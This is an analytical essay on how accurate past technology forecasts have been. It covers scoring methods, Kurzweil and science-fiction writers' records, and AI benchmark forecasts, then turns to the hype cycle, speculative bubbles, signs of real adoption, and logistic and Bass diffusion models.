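RAND's 1964 study predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) points out that if the facility means something like the internet, the forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

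Researchers who score old forecasts usually leave out the vaguest ones, which changes what they measure. Kott and Perconti dropped statements such as "growing role of information", which probably removed some easy successes. They also removed the caveats from other statements, which held forecasters to more than they had said. A forecast that a weapon might be possible if research went well became a forecast that it would be available.

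A forecast's score also depends on who judges it. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that Albright's eight judges differed greatly in how many of the 100 innovations they thought had occurred. They agreed most on plainly worded forecasts, such as satellites that broadcast directly to homes, and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

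Kott and Perconti collected 637 assessments from ten senior scientists, all civilian employees of the US Army. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the most knowledgeable judges. Most assessments marked a forecast as right or wrong, but the judges could also award partial credit. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Counting forecasts that were at least half right as successes gives 81%, and counting those that pointed to a promising and active area of research gives 89%. The last measure is too lenient to be of much use, since a weapon that has never worked can count as a success as long as its development is still funded. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, summarised the result as "76% or better".

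### Whether it exists or whether people use it

In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because someone had built one by then, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 did not. A study's success rate will therefore depend heavily on how many of its forecasts are about a technology existing and how many are about it becoming common.

Kott and Perconti deliberately scored only whether a technology was available, not how widely it was adopted. They counted it as available if any technologically developed country had a fully tested prototype, a product for sale or even an experimental system in use. They argued that how widely armies adopt a weapon depends on whether there is a war, and that readiness is easier to judge objectively than adoption. This standard is reasonable for an army deciding what to research, but by the same standard the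 Picturephone was a complete success in 1970, even though almost nobody wanted it when it was on sale in Pittsburgh.

Halal's panel is the only one of the five that systematically predicted adoption, and its reported errors are remarkably small but hard to interpret. Kott and Perconti cite an average error of +3/−1 years from Halal's 2013 article, but the slides for a later talk, Halal (2016), *IT, Digital Economy, and Global Change*, give +1/−3. Neither source explains which sign means late. TechCast also checked its own forecasts, apparently by asking experts whether a technology had reached 30% adoption. Some of its forecasts don't specify what to count. One forecast in the slides is that AI will replace "routine knowledge work" in about 2025, give or take six years, and deciding what counts as 30% of that would itself require expert judgment.

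### Rewarding forecasters for honest doubt

A success rate ignores how confident the forecaster was. Most old forecasts come without probabilities, but Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts on their main list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that many to come true, but only about 45 did. He notes that they also gave a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, for which they would accept roughly even bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favor correspond to a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were likelier than that.

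The Brier score is the usual way to score probability forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *q*, the score is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't, and lower is better. Giving all 100 innovations a 90% chance when 45 of them come true produces an average of 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. Answering 50% every time, which requires no knowledge of technology, would have scored 0.25. On this reading, Kahn and Wiener did much worse than that despite knowing a lot about computers.

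The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely expects a score of 0.24 for saying so and 0.33 for claiming 90%. Public forecasters usually have an incentive to exaggerate, because confident predictions attract more attention and few people check them later.

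A good Brier score doesn't show that a forecaster is skilled, because anyone can do well by choosing easy questions. Muehlhauser would like to compare old forecasts with a simple baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a straight line through past data, but no such baseline exists for most of them.

### Kurzweil: 86% or 7%

Assessments of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions show how much a score depends on the scorer. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that of 147 predictions, 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for a combined 86%. Dan Luu, a software engineer, checked the Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis had cited and found that 7% were accurate.

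The two figures may not cover exactly the same predictions. Diamandis's numbers match those in Kurzweil's 2010 review of his own forecasts for 2009, which he made in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, later had volunteers score the book's forecasts for 2009, and they rated about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. In a second round, on its forecasts for 2019, false outnumbered true by almost three to one. Karnofsky cites both results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The volunteers' scores are probably the best guide of the three, because several people did the scoring and they had no reputation at stake.

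Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most of their text by dictating to a computer. By then, dictation software worked reasonably well, but nearly everyone still typed. A scorer can give the forecast at least partial credit only by treating it as a claim about speech recognition rather than about how most text would be produced. Kurzweil often described new technology through the lives of its future users, so he made many forecasts like this.

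Luu also objects to how Kurzweil made his forecasts. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year every year within a decade. Luu found that the actual rate was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that it was not accelerating. Kurzweil had rounded the rate up and then assumed it would accelerate. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, which was still 13 years away.

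### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wanted a sample of people who had thought about the future but were not famous for being right about it. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The research firm Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and scored those with horizons of at least 30 years. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the author's average horizon.

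Arb also recorded whether each prediction was about what technology could do or about how it would interact with the economy or culture. The last column below is the difference between Arb's totals and its figures for capability. All percentages exclude predictions that Arb found ambiguous.

| Author | All predictions | What technology could do | Technology's interaction with the economy or culture |
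|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) |

Karnofsky considers this record "fine". Asimov impressed him most, for example by predicting in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though Asimov also wrongly expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were hard to get wrong, such as the absence of time travel, and only 1 of his 17 difficult predictions came true. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good or bad record, but he argues that a 50% success rate on difficult questions is high enough to take such forecasts seriously. He also thinks that current forecasts of advanced AI involve far more work than these writers put in.

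Luu disagrees on both points. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists so that the choice of names would be independent. All had poor records. Michio Kaku scored 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%, and several others had written too vaguely to score. Luu thinks these futurists applied one or two big ideas to subjects they understood superficially and never seriously examined their past mistakes. Luu argues that some of today's long-range forecasters, including people worried about AI, share these habits.

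The predictors Luu rated highly knew their fields well. But Luu picked them from memory and acknowledges that this could introduce bias. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. That takes skill, but his score is another example of how little a success rate means without some measure of difficulty.

Luu and Karnofsky graded different people by different standards, so their percentages don't directly conflict. Karnofsky has the better argument on whether long-range forecasts deserve any attention. Luu's evidence matters more to someone about to spend money on a particular prediction, for whom even Asimov's 44% would be alarming.

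### Forecasts of AI

Armstrong's earlier paper with Kaj Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), analysed 95 predictions of when machines would match human intelligence, going back to 1950. More than a third put the event 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. The economist Herbert Simon, for instance, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. If such forecasts had followed the evidence, the gap should have changed as the field developed. But a twenty-year horizon is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to excite people and too far away for anyone to check soon.

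Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. People had cited the finding for years as evidence that expertise was useless for predicting AI, which is a reason to check studies that score forecasts as well as the forecasts themselves.

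Many of those early forecasts were too optimistic. More recently, forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks.

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind, 2021 | Best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| The same | Best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, by June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
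| The same | Best accuracy at recognising deliberately distorted images, by June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 2.3% and 8.6% likely | It did, in July 2025 |
| Biosecurity experts, winter of 2024–25 | When will AI match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test? | After 2030 | By April 2025 |

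Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, organised the Hypermind forecasts, which covered four questions. Two of the results fell outside the range that forecasters had considered 90% likely. Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH, and the error was especially large for a horizon of less than a year. Progress on distorted images was slower than they expected.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the exercises behind the last two rows. Its superforecasters had earned that title through accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions about events months away. Across four AI benchmarks, they gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of about 10%, while the experts gave them about 25%. Both groups did badly, but the experts' knowledge of AI seems to have helped. The four results are not independent evidence, since one unexpected advance in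 language models could make all four forecasts too low.

Forecasts for 2025 were less one-sided. About 400 people forecast benchmark scores a year ahead in a survey by the website AI Digest at the end of 2024, and their median forecasts were mostly close. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, overestimated the pace of progress. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace it described. Forecasters may have learned from their earlier mistakes, or these may have been different people, since anyone who volunteers for a survey about AI has probably been following it closely.

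### Do capability and adoption forecasts err in opposite directions?

Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 underestimated AI, whereas earlier forecasters overestimated sales of expert systems and the number of robotaxis. This suggests that people underestimate what machines will be able to do and overestimate how much others will use them. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the impression, from reading many old predictions, that futurists are fairly accurate about what will be feasible, often too optimistic about timing, and poor at predicting which products will be popular.

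The science-fiction writers' scores support part of this. All three did better on capability than on the economy and culture. Together they got 51% of their capability forecasts right, and 35% of those about the economy and culture. But a success rate doesn't show whether the wrong forecasts were too high or too low. If a product ends up in a third of homes, a forecast that it would fail and a forecast that nearly every home would have one both count as wrong.

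Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to predict an event too early as too late, and Mullins found the same. Both results have a serious limitation, because a forecast's error in years can't be measured until the predicted event happens. In Mullins's statistical sample of 423 forecasts, only 236 had come true at any date. Some of the other 187 were about quantities or conditions for which lateness means little, but the rest include the most over-optimistic forecasts. Leaving them out is a form of survivorship bias that makes forecasters look more balanced than they were.

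Forecasts have clearly erred in both directions. Simon and many others overestimated AI's capability. In the early 1980s, McKinsey reportedly told AT&T to expect 900,000 American mobile-phone subscribers by 2000, but there were more than 100 million. The International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power year after year. Famous cases like these can't show whether overestimates or underestimates are more common.

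Asking the same people both kinds of question at the same time would be more convincing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants underestimated AI benchmark results but overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would be in 2024 and how many machines would be removing carbon dioxide from the air. That fits the pattern of opposite errors, but it compares software with heavy industry. AI Digest's survey asked only about AI, and its results went the other way. The benchmark forecasts were about right, but the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was nearly twice the median forecast. Revenue is only a rough measure of adoption, since it can double because existing customers spend more, and the survey results cover a single year. Still, this is one of the few direct comparisons, so the evidence for opposite errors is weak.

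If the errors do run in opposite directions, they can cancel out. Suppose a forecaster expects that in three years AI will be able to do 20% of office tasks and companies will hand over half of those, so that AI does 10% of the work. Three years later, AI can do 50% of the tasks and companies hand over a fifth of them. The forecast of 10% is right, even though the forecaster underestimated capability and overestimated adoption, each by a factor of 2.5. A scorer who checks only the final number would trust this forecaster's next prediction, which could be badly wrong if companies' willingness to hand over tasks changes at a different speed from the technology.

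## Signs that separated hype from traction

Scoring old forecasts shows how often people were wrong, but judging a new technology requires signs that appear before the outcome. Attention, such as press coverage and investment, is the easiest sign to observe. The hype cycle, a chart that the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995 and that many companies consult before they buy, is also mainly based on attention.

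### Gartner's curve

The chart Jackie Fenn invented plots a technology's visibility over time, as she and a colleague later explained to Gartner's clients in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003). After a breakthrough or public demonstration, visibility climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", when the press is excited but almost nobody has adopted the technology. The first products disappoint, and visibility drops into a "trough of disillusionment". Better products then bring a gentler climb, which often starts when far fewer than 5% of potential buyers have adopted the technology and ends at about 30%, where a "plateau of productivity" begins. Most technologies with few obstacles reach the plateau in five to eight years, though "fast-track" ones take two to four years and "long-fuse" ones take one or two decades.

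Linden and Fenn sensibly advise companies not to buy a technology because it is fashionable or ignore it because it is not. They also make the testable claim that most technologies go through a peak and a trough, and the curve's shape implies a second testable claim, that technologies in the trough usually recover.

Media speculation drives the first part of Gartner's hype cycle curve, while performance and adoption drive the second. Gartner's analysts place a young technology on the curve mainly by its hype and an older one mainly by its maturity. In *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, Campani and Vaglio (2014) produced a similar shape by adding two curves. The first was the number of scientific papers per year, which rises and then falls. The second was the number of patents per year, which rises and levels off because Campani and Vaglio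 assumed that patenting depends on the total stock of papers.

Nobody knows how many patents should count as much as one paper, so Campani and Vaglio set the peak for papers to 1 and the peak for patents to 0.5. Even then, the dip appears only if patenting starts late enough. In their data on organic LEDs, a technology for screens and lighting, patents started about five years after papers, and there was no dip. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 simulation, produces an overshoot from feedback between expectations, media attention and technical progress. These models show how a hype cycle could happen, but not how often hype cycles occur.

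### Why one count finds a fifth and another finds most

In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024), The Economist estimated that "perhaps a fifth" of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to despondency to widespread use. Many others spread without a period of despondency. Of the technologies that do go through one, it estimated that six in ten do not recover.

If both estimates describe the same set of technologies, about 50 of every 100 enter the trough. Of those 50, 20 (40%) recover and 30 do not. An investor who buys in the trough, expecting the recovery the curve shows, would lose more often than not.

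A study by Kaivo-Oja (2020) seems to contradict this. Truong's *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) reports that the study analysed 151 emerging technologies and found that most went through all five stages before widespread acceptance. But Kaivo-Oja apparently took the technologies from Gartner's own charts, where analysts had already placed each one on the curve. The charts can therefore show how quickly a technology moved along the curve, but not whether the curve has the right shape.

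Selection alone could produce both results. Suppose that of 100 technologies, 50 fall into the trough and 20 of those recover. If analysts chart only the 50 that fell and later remove 25 of the 30 that stayed down, 20 of the remaining 25, or 80%, will have followed the full path, compared with 20% of the original 100.

Gartner's analysts now keep each technology on some Hype Cycle charts for at most three years, to make room for newer ones, so those charts can't follow a technology through a cycle of five to eight years. The analysts also try not to move a technology backwards, because that would mean admitting a mistake. They did move two kinds of AI service backwards in 2024, but the practice generally makes technologies look as if they are progressing even when their markets are not.

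Linden and Fenn also have a name for nearly every exception to the curve. "Phoenix" technologies, such as intelligent agents, cycle repeatedly between enthusiasm and disillusionment. "Ghosts" work but attract too few users. Other technologies become part of different products, lose to a competitor or, like expert systems, shrink to a niche. These descriptions are useful, but together they cover almost every possible outcome, so it is hard to imagine a result that would count against the curve.

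Whether a technology failed or recovered also depends on what counts as the same technology. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen treat software agents as one concept that has been through the hype cycle several times, and they describe AI as a changing collection of techniques, each with its own cycle. The agents of 1994 and 2024 count as a recovery if they are one technology, and as a failure and a new arrival if they are two.

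Researchers who compared Gartner's hype cycle charts with each other have mostly been critical. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) combined charts from different years to test the model. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) found "incongruences" in Gartner's technology databases. They still thought peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, though not necessarily with Gartner's model. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) looked at internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and concluded that their hype patterns "vary a lot".

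Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed Gartner's annual charts in an article reprinted by Machine Learning Times as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). He found that few technologies had followed a recognisable cycle, and that the charts had missed most of the important technologies until late. According to the critic David Gerard, the smartphone first appeared on the charts in 2006, already past its peak. Gerard also notes that people promoting failed technologies favour the hype cycle because it implies that success is inevitable.

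The Economist's estimate is therefore more credible than Kaivo-Oja's result, though it depends on which technologies count as breakthroughs. The model does fit some cases. *A model for picking technology winners?*, a review of Fenn's 2008 book on the model, follows radio-frequency identification tags through all five stages.

Generative AI fits the hype cycle less well. Gartner (2024) placed it just past the peak in August 2024, when 40% of American adults were using it. According to Linden and Fenn, a technology at its peak normally has almost no adopters, and one with 30% adoption is reaching the plateau. Generative AI's share of work hours was still small, which would put it much earlier on the curve. Its position therefore depends on whether one measures attention, users or hours.

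### Speculative bubbles

Investors' money might be a better sign than press coverage, because investors lose money when they are wrong. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch studied why some innovations attract speculative bubbles and others don't. They point out that most bubble researchers study only innovations that had bubbles, without checking whether those that didn't have bubbles shared the same features.

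They therefore started with 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, whether or not investors had speculated on them, and read newspapers and business histories from the time. (The publisher's summary of Goldfarb and Kirsch gives a larger sample of 88 technologies over 150 years.) They found that four factors together make a bubble more likely:

- Uncertainty about which companies will make money from the innovation, and how.
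- "Pure-play" companies, whose fortunes depend on it. University of Maryland's *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* gives the example of Tesla, which is a more exciting bet on electric cars than General Motors.
- A story that leads many investors to the same belief, often after a dramatic event such as Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic.
- Inexperienced investors.

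The online toy shop eToys had all four signs. In February 2000 investors valued it at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, although its sales for all of 1999 were about what Toys "R" Us could take in a day. Investors believed that internet companies had to grow fast and worry about profits later. Many were new to the business. Venture capitalists with less than five years' experience made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s, but recent entrants made 40% in 2000. eToys closed in March 2001.

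The finding about inexperienced investors is partly circular. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a rise and fall in prices a "bubble" only if many novices were entering the market and investors had a recognisable story, so two of the four factors are also part of the definition. Testing whether the four factors predict any large rise and fall in prices would be more convincing.

A bubble is also a poor guide to whether people will use the technology. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in 1926 to $568 in 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Households did not lose interest in radio, and buying toys online became normal too. Goldfarb and Kirsch's sample includes only innovations that became important enough for economic historians to list, so it can show that bubbles are compatible with success, but not whether they make it more or less likely.

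A boom is weak evidence that a crash is coming. In *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann examined stock markets around the world since the start of the twentieth century and found that a crash was only slightly more likely after a boom than at other times. He studied whole markets, and shares in a single new technology may behave differently. But his result helps correct the impression left by lists of famous bubbles, which omit the booms that did not end in a crash.

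### The innovation itself

A different line of research ignores attention and looks at the innovation's own properties. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, the sociologist Everett Rogers identified five attributes that affect how quickly people adopt something new:

- Relative advantage: how much better it is than what it replaces.
- Compatibility: how well it fits people's values, habits and needs.
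- Complexity: how hard it is to understand and use.
- Trialability: whether people can try it on a small scale first.
- Observability: whether other people can see the results.

Hybrid corn, which Iowa farmers took up in the 1930s, did well on most of Rogers's five attributes of innovations. It produced larger harvests on the same land, farmers could test it on a few acres, and their neighbours could see how it grew. Its main drawback was that farmers had to buy new seed every year instead of saving their own. Rogers reported that the five attributes explained between 49% and 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread.

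In 1982, Louis Tornatzky and Katherine Klein combined the results of 75 articles to test how the characteristics of innovations relate to their adoption. Only three characteristics had a consistent relationship with adoption. Innovations with a relative advantage and high compatibility were more likely to be adopted, and complex ones were less likely. The evidence for trialability and observability was much less consistent.

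Tornatzky and Klein also criticized most of the studies for looking back at decisions that people had already made. They thought researchers should measure an innovation's characteristics first and then see who adopts it. A farmer who has planted hybrid corn for five years will naturally say that it has a relative advantage. If adopting something makes people rate it more highly, the ratings will seem to explain adoption very well but won't help predict it. The high percentages that Rogers reported may partly reflect this.

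The same problem makes relative advantage hard to use as an early sign. Enthusiasts believe their technology has one, and the Picturephone's trial users were enthusiastic. Behavior that results from a relative advantage, such as continuing to pay for the technology, is a safer sign.

### Six candidate signs

The cases above suggest six signs that are more concrete than Rogers's attributes. The first is whether a single adopter benefits without waiting for others. A company with an expert system benefited even if no other company had one, whereas a clinic that added Semantic Web markup didn't benefit until someone else built a booking agent. An outsider can usually judge this before the product exists.

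A second sign is that users pay from the budgets that cover their day-to-day operations. Research grants and innovation budgets often pay for finding out whether a technology works, so spending from them suggests that buyers are curious more than satisfied. The price also has to cover the seller's costs. Customers of eToys paid with their own money, but the company was deliberately selling at a loss, so its rapid sales growth was poor evidence that the business would last.

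The third sign is that use continues after the pilot, which is hard to see from the total number of systems in use. Suppose customers install 100 systems in the first year and double the number of new installations each year, but abandon a fifth of all existing systems annually, as Gill's survey suggests they did with expert systems. The number in use grows from 100 to 280, 624 and then 1,299 in the fourth year, only 13% below the 1,500 there would be without abandonment. But only 51 of the first 100 systems are still running. A supplier that reports only the total can hide the abandonment until sales slow down.

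The technology also has to stay affordable to maintain, and it should fit the systems people already have. These criteria are versions of Rogers's complexity and compatibility that also account for cost. For example, an expert system could be easy to use and still need a specialist to revise its rules every month.

The last sign is a falling cost per completed task, which is different from a falling price. If a program charges $1 per attempt, produces a usable result half the time, and needs a clerk to spend $6 worth of time checking each attempt, a completed task costs $7 ÷ 0.5 = $14. Halving the program's price lowers that cost only to $13. Raising its success rate to 90% lowers the cost to $7.78, even at the original price.

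The table applies these signs to four visions that failed, came late or were only partly realised, and to two successes. Each column is for a year when excitement was high and the outcome still uncertain. A dagger (†) marks answers that depend on evidence from later years.

| Sign | Expert systems, 1986 | Semantic Web, 2006 | Software agents, 1995 | Self-driving cars, 2017 | Web, 1995 | Smartphones, 2008 |
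|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adopter gains alone | Yes | No | Mostly no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operating budgets pay | Partly† | No | Rarely† | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use continues after the pilot | Mostly no† | Partly† | No† | Yes† | Yes | Yes |
| Upkeep stays affordable | No | No | No† | Still unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Fits existing systems | Mostly no | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Cost per completed task falls | For some users | Unclear | Unclear | Still unclear | Yes | Mostly no |

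The early web showed all the signs of traction. One of its first uses, in 1991, was looking up phone numbers at CERN, the physics laboratory where Berners-Lee invented it, which was useful even if nobody outside the laboratory had a website. By 1995 people were paying monthly to reach it through the computers and telephone lines they already had. It was also easy to maintain, because a broken link spoiled only one page.

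The last sign is based on the cost of existing tasks, so it will miss demand for things people couldn't do before. A call on an iPhone in 2008 was no cheaper than one on an ordinary phone, and the owner usually had to pay for a data plan as well. People bought smartphones largely to do new things, such as reading websites on a bus.

Three signs separate the two successes from the other four cases: payment from operating budgets, affordable upkeep and a good fit with existing systems. This evidence is weaker than it looks. A meaningless sign present in two of the six cases would have a 1 in 15 chance of matching exactly the two successes. With six such signs, the chance that at least one would do so is 34%. The chance that three or more would is only about 1 in 200, but that assumes the signs are independent and the scoring is impartial. The signs are not independent, because high upkeep makes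 companies less willing to pay, and the scoring may be biased, because anyone filling in the table in 2026 knows which technologies succeeded. The signs are more useful for deciding what to ask about a technology than for calculating its chances of success.

### Which signs were visible at the time

Observers could have seen in 2001 that the Semantic Web needed publishers and developers to adopt it at the same time, and in 1994 that Telescript needed shops to accept its agents. Companies could see just as easily whether a technology fit their existing systems, for instance when they had to buy special workstations to run an expert system.

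Upkeep was partly visible. INPUT had raised the issue of maintenance costs in 1985, but nobody yet had several years of bills for most expert systems. Payment was also partly visible, because suppliers knew their revenue but often didn't know why customers were spending. They could have asked which department was paying and whether it planned to buy again.

Continued use is the most direct sign of traction, but it is also the last to appear. By the time Gill could measure it, investors in expert-system companies had already lost their money. Someone who waits for this sign will avoid most failures but be late to most successes. A company that has to build a factory may have good reason to wait that long, but a buyer who can easily cancel doesn't need to.

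### A false positive and a false negative

XCON, DEC's order-checking system, is the clearest false positive. By 1986 DEC had been using and maintaining it for about six years. It fitted into DEC's existing order process and didn't depend on other companies adopting expert systems. XCON seemed to pass all six tests, and it did work for DEC. The mistake was to conclude that thousands of other companies had a similar problem.

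Few companies resembled DEC, which had an unusually large number of complicated orders and the specialists to keep its expert system's rules up to date. Better evidence was available at the time, since many of the computer users INPUT interviewed for its 1986 forecast saw no worthwhile use for AI. Signs of traction need to hold for ordinary customers, whom suppliers seldom feature in their brochures.

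Video on demand is a false negative. In 2003 Linden and Fenn listed it among the ghosts, technologies that "basically work" but lack enough user interest or business justification. The six signs would have supported that classification. Many homes had connections too slow for films, so video on demand fitted poorly with existing systems. Trials had been expensive, and people could rent a DVD from a shop for a few dollars.

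When Netflix began streaming films over the internet in 2007, many households had already bought faster connections for other reasons, so Netflix didn't have to pay for them. Video on demand went on to become one of the main ways people watch television. A forecaster in 2003 could have read every sign correctly and still misjudged the outcome, because the systems that video on demand needed to fit were about to change. Linden and Fenn partly allowed for this in the same report by also naming video on demand as a long-fuse technology, one that might take a decade or two.

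## How fast technologies spread once they catch on

A buyer who waits until a technology has clearly caught on will be late, but how late depends on how fast it then spreads. Researchers usually describe that spread with either the logistic curve or the Bass model.

The logistic curve is the standard equation for an S-curve:

*s*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *s*(*t*) is the share of a population that uses the technology at time *t*, and *K* is the ceiling, the share that will eventually use it. The midpoint *m* is the time when use reaches half the ceiling, *b* sets how steep the curve is, and e is the constant 2.718... Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.39/*b* years, or about 4.4 years when *b* is 1.

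The logistic curve describes the pattern without explaining it. Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, proposed an explanation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Some people buy a new product on their own initiative, and others buy it because of those who already have it. In the notation of *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, the equation is:

*f*(*t*) / (1 − *F*(*t*)) = *p* + *qF*(*t*)

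*F*(*t*) is the share of eventual buyers who have bought by time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is how fast that share is growing. Dividing *f*(*t*) by 1 − *F*(*t*), the share still to buy, gives the rate at which the remaining people are buying. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, is the part of that rate that doesn't depend on other buyers. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, is how much that rate rises as more people own the product. If *p* is zero, the model becomes a logistic curve.

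Suppose 1,000 people will eventually buy a product, *p* is 0.01 a year and *q* is 0.4 a year. Sales start at 10 a year. Once 500 people own the product, the other 500 buy at a rate of 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.21 a year, so sales are 105 a year. Once 900 own it, the rate is 0.37, but only 100 people are left to buy, so sales fall to 37 a year. Sales peak after ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*) years, which is about nine years in this example.

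Bass tested the model on historical data for eleven kinds of consumer durables, and it predicted the size and timing of their sales peaks well. The model is much harder to use before a launch. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, an online marketing textbook, gives averages between 0.0007 and 0.03 for *p* and between 0.38 and 0.53 for *q*. With *q* at 0.38, moving *p* from the top of its range to the bottom delays the peak from year 6 to year 17.

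### Two products that look alike for three years

The ceiling is even harder to estimate. The table shows two hypothetical products that follow logistic curves. The first has a ceiling of 10%, a *b* of 0.605 and a midpoint of 5.87 years. The second has a ceiling of 80%, a *b* of 0.556 and a midpoint of 10.12 years.

| Year | Share with a 10% ceiling | Share with an 80% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
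| 2 | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| 3 | 1.50% | 1.50% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 38.6% |
| 15 | 10.0% | 75.0% |

In the first three years, adoption of the two products never differs by more than about 0.01 percentage points. A survey of 5,000 people would have a margin of error more than twenty times as large. The product with the lower ceiling is slightly ahead in year 2, but by year 15 the other has more than seven times as many users.

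Adoption curves with high and low ceilings look alike early on because both are almost exponential when the ceiling has hardly begun to slow them. Forecasters therefore need other evidence about the ceiling, such as interviews with ordinary customers about whether they have the problem the product solves. The early growth in expert-system sales, for instance, did not show how few companies would want one.

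### Hybrid corn and profit

Researchers can study what determines how fast a technology spreads and where its adoption levels off. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) fitted logistic curves to the use of hybrid seed in American states and smaller crop-reporting districts. This reduced the differences among areas to three numbers: when adoption began, how steep the curve was and where it levelled off.

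Adoption began at different times partly because hybrid corn bred for Iowa did not suit Alabama. Each region had to wait for breeders to develop suitable seed and for companies to sell it, which they did first where they expected the most profit. Griliches attributed differences in how fast adoption rose and where it leveled off at least partly to how much farmers gained from switching. In Iowa, where they gained a lot, hybrid corn went from about a tenth of the crop to nine-tenths in roughly four years.

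Profitability is close to what Rogers called relative advantage, but Griliches estimated it from figures such as corn yields and the acreage on a typical farm. His method avoids much of the problem Tornatzky and Klein found in studies that ask people to rate something they have already adopted.

Griliches later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with the logistic curve, because it treats time as the driver of adoption. In an appendix to his thesis, he had explored a model in which the rate of adoption depended directly on profitability. His concern applies to any technology that keeps improving. If better seed or a better language model makes switching worthwhile for more people, the eventual number of users rises, and a curve that fits all the past data will still predict too few.

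### Lags between countries

Comparisons across many technologies show much longer delays than Iowa's. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Later studies gave similar results. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2022) estimated 42 years from 25 technologies, and *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, estimated 41 years from 31.

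These lags measure when a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most people there use it. In the World Intellectual Property Organization study, developing economies used technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones.

The 45-year average is also a poor guide to any particular technology. A 2008 draft by Comin and Hobijn put the average at 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39 years, according to an Ars Technica article quoted by the Foresight Institute. The article reported that the lag was 4.3 years shorter, on average, for technologies invented ten years later. Applying the 45-year average to software released today would ignore this trend.

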